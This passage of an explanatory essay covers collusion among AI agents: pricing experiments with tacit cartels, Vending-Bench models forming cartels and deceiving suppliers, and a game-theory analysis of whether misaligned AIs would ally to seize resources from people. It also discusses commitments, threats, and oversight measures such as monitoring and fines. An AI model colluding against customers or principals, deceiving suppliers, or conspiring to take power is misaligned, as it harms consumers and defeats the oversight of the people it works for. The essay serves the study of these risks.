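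The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With a reminder in the instructions that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, the average price was $1.69. With a warning against undermining profitability, prices were even higher and profits were close to a monopolist's.

After each round the agents wrote plans for the next one, sometimes warning against starting a price war. The researchers tested whether these warnings affected prices by rewinding the runs, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting the agent choose again. The agent then charged substantially more. In 2026 the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices, and the average price was $1.79.

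A shopkeeper could therefore end up in something like a cartel without meaning to. Asking the AI beforehand wouldn't help much, since GPT-4 told the researchers that it would never collude. Buyers' agents can also collude against a seller. When two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value under one set of instructions and less than 1% under another.

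### How well does collusion hold up?

Sellers who keep prices high together are always tempted to undercut one another. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four firms, each of which earns 0.20 per round if they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves each of the others with 0.08. The sellers' situation is much like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the public gains when they defect.

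Lee tested cheap models from four companies in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of each. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly makes over competing firms, compared with 72% for Gemini agents and 24% for DeepSeek agents. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers. Mixing models from different companies did not by itself reduce collusion.

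*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that other kinds of difference between agents do reduce collusion. Its agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long period, while "short-sighted" ones aimed for immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
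| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, at 21%, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed. These results are compatible with Lee's if the outcome depends on whether the agents have the same goals and information rather than on which company made them.

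How a firm sets up its agent can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries, and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices.

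All of these markets are simulations, but there is some evidence from real ones. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. (That software didn't use language models.)

Agents that can send messages sometimes form open cartels. Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12 simulated business runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. But such agreements are weak when nobody can enforce them. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three newer models, although all of them deceived their suppliers.

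A cartel of AIs that could make binding commitments would be much more stable, because each AI could commit to charging at least the agreed minimum price on condition that the others did the same.

### Would misaligned AIs side with each other?

If AIs were powerful and misaligned, collusion between them could harm people far more than high prices would. Some people hope that if several such AIs had different goals, their rivalry would keep humanity safe. The AIs would have no loyalty to one another, so any of them might gain by exposing another's plans, and people could choose the conditions in which the AIs first meet. Hammond and colleagues note that more and more proposals for building safer AI involve several AIs, and warn that collusion could defeat the proposals that set AIs against each other.

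But AIs can form an alliance without loyalty, provided each expects more from the others than from people. Suppose people control 100 units of resources, and two AIs could try to seize them and take half each. If the attempt fails, each AI loses 10 units. An AI that exposes the plan gets a reward of 10 from people. If s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, joining it is better for an AI when

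50s − 10(1 − s) > 10,

which is true if s is more than one third. If people offered a reward of 30, s would have to be more than two thirds.

That chance of success depends partly on whether the AIs can trust each other, and they may have better ways to build trust than people do. They might prove their intentions to one another or build a joint successor. People who hadn't solved alignment couldn't check such a proof or tell what goals the successor had. One of the AIs could help them check, but it would then have to share the gains with another party.

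Colonial history offers a parallel. Empires that hated each other still divided territory at the expense of the people who lived there. A local leader could offer to help one empire against the other, but the empires negotiated with each other far more often than with him, and each had more to offer the other than he did.

This argument shows that people can't rely on rivalry alone, but it doesn't show that an alliance is inevitable. People can raise the reward and build a record of delivering it. Matolcsi's offer of real planets to an AI that spares people is an extreme version of this. A single informer may also be enough to stop the plan. If the plan needs ten AIs and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is about 35%. That chance rises to 90% if the ten are copies that all make the same decision.

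The experiments so far are inconclusive. Anthropic's agents sabotaged each other as soon as they met, whereas the pricing agents found a shared advantage without communicating. But the pricing agents had hundreds of rounds to find it and to punish cheats. AIs planning to take power might have only one chance, and each would have to worry about what its partners would do afterwards.

### When a little progress makes conflict worse

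Better cooperation skills could also harm the AIs that have them and their principals. Making commitments somewhat more credible may lead to more threats, and Clifton adds that losses are greater overall in some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's unpublished models.

Suppose an AI can demand 10 points from each target and threaten to destroy 30 of the target's points if the target refuses. The AI would lose 1 point by carrying out the threat. One target in five never gives in. The others give in if they expect to lose more than 10 points by refusing.

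If the AI's commitments hold only 20% of the time, a target that refuses loses 6 points on average. No target gives in, so the AI has no reason to make threats. If the commitments hold 50% of the time, a target that refuses loses 15 points on average. Four in five targets then give in, which makes threats profitable. The AI punishes half of those that refuse, so one threat in ten destroys 31 points, whereas no points were destroyed before. If the commitments always hold, two threats in ten end this way.

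The destruction would stop if the targets that never give in could prove that they never will, because the AI would then leave them alone. The danger comes from AIs learning to make binding commitments before they learn to show each other those commitments. Commitment can also make a misjudgement permanent, as with the two AIs that each locked in a demand for 60 points.

An AI known to make concessions has a different problem: others can take advantage of it. The pricing experiments show a mild form of this. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and largely held to it, while its rivals charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. It earned the least of the three models that colluded. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one that charged less also earned more.

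The stakes are higher when the alternative to a deal is war. If rivals know that an AI will accept 30 points out of 100 to avoid a war, they will demand 70, and whoever the AI bargains for then has a reason to replace it with a stubborn AI.

### What could developers do about it?

Developers could focus on abilities that help prevent destruction, rather than making AIs better at every kind of deal. For example, removing spite from AIs and making them more cautious about permanent commitments would do little to help a cartel. Other abilities have beneficial and harmful uses that are harder to separate. A method for proving that an AI is obeying an arms treaty could also prove that it is sticking to a price agreed with competitors.

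People would also have to say which conflicts they want AIs to avoid. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment were trying to avoid a price war, which hurts sellers but helps their customers. An AI trained to avoid every conflict that hurts both sides might stop competing in markets where people want it to.

Another precaution is to keep agreements between AIs visible to their principals, who could then reject them. This helps most when AIs might conspire against the people they work for. It helps much less when the principals profit, as a shop owner may when prices stay high. A regulator would need to see the agreements too, but the agents in the pricing experiments made none. Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee points out, so it is unclear how it applies to such agents. Reading the agents' written reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard either, as Lee and Park (2026)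 found with nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive*.

Regulators could instead monitor prices and make collusion less profitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested this with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. It scored their prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With no intervention, agents whose instructions favoured high prices scored 0.57. Warning them that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. Deducting damages from their profits, in proportion to how much and how long they overcharged, reduced it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that picked random prices near the competitive level pushed prices below that level. Garra ran each version only seven times, but Lee describes a similar result from *Institutional AI* (2026), in which outside enforcement reduced collusion and a ban in the agents' instructions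 did not.

Enforcement of this kind should work for shops. It would offer little protection against AIs powerful enough to disable whoever fines them.

Developers could also avoid the trouble of being known to concede by choosing measures that leave bargaining power unchanged, as safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) aim to do. But an SPI protects only the parties to the bargain. Suppose two misaligned AIs are sure they could seize people's 100 units, but think there is a 40% chance that they would then destroy everything by fighting over it. Each expects 30 units from the attempt, so each would stay loyal if people offered it 35. If an SPI replaces the fight with a harmless contest, each expects 50 and would reject that offer. If the AIs instead served two rival governments, the same SPI could prevent a war that would kill people on both sides.
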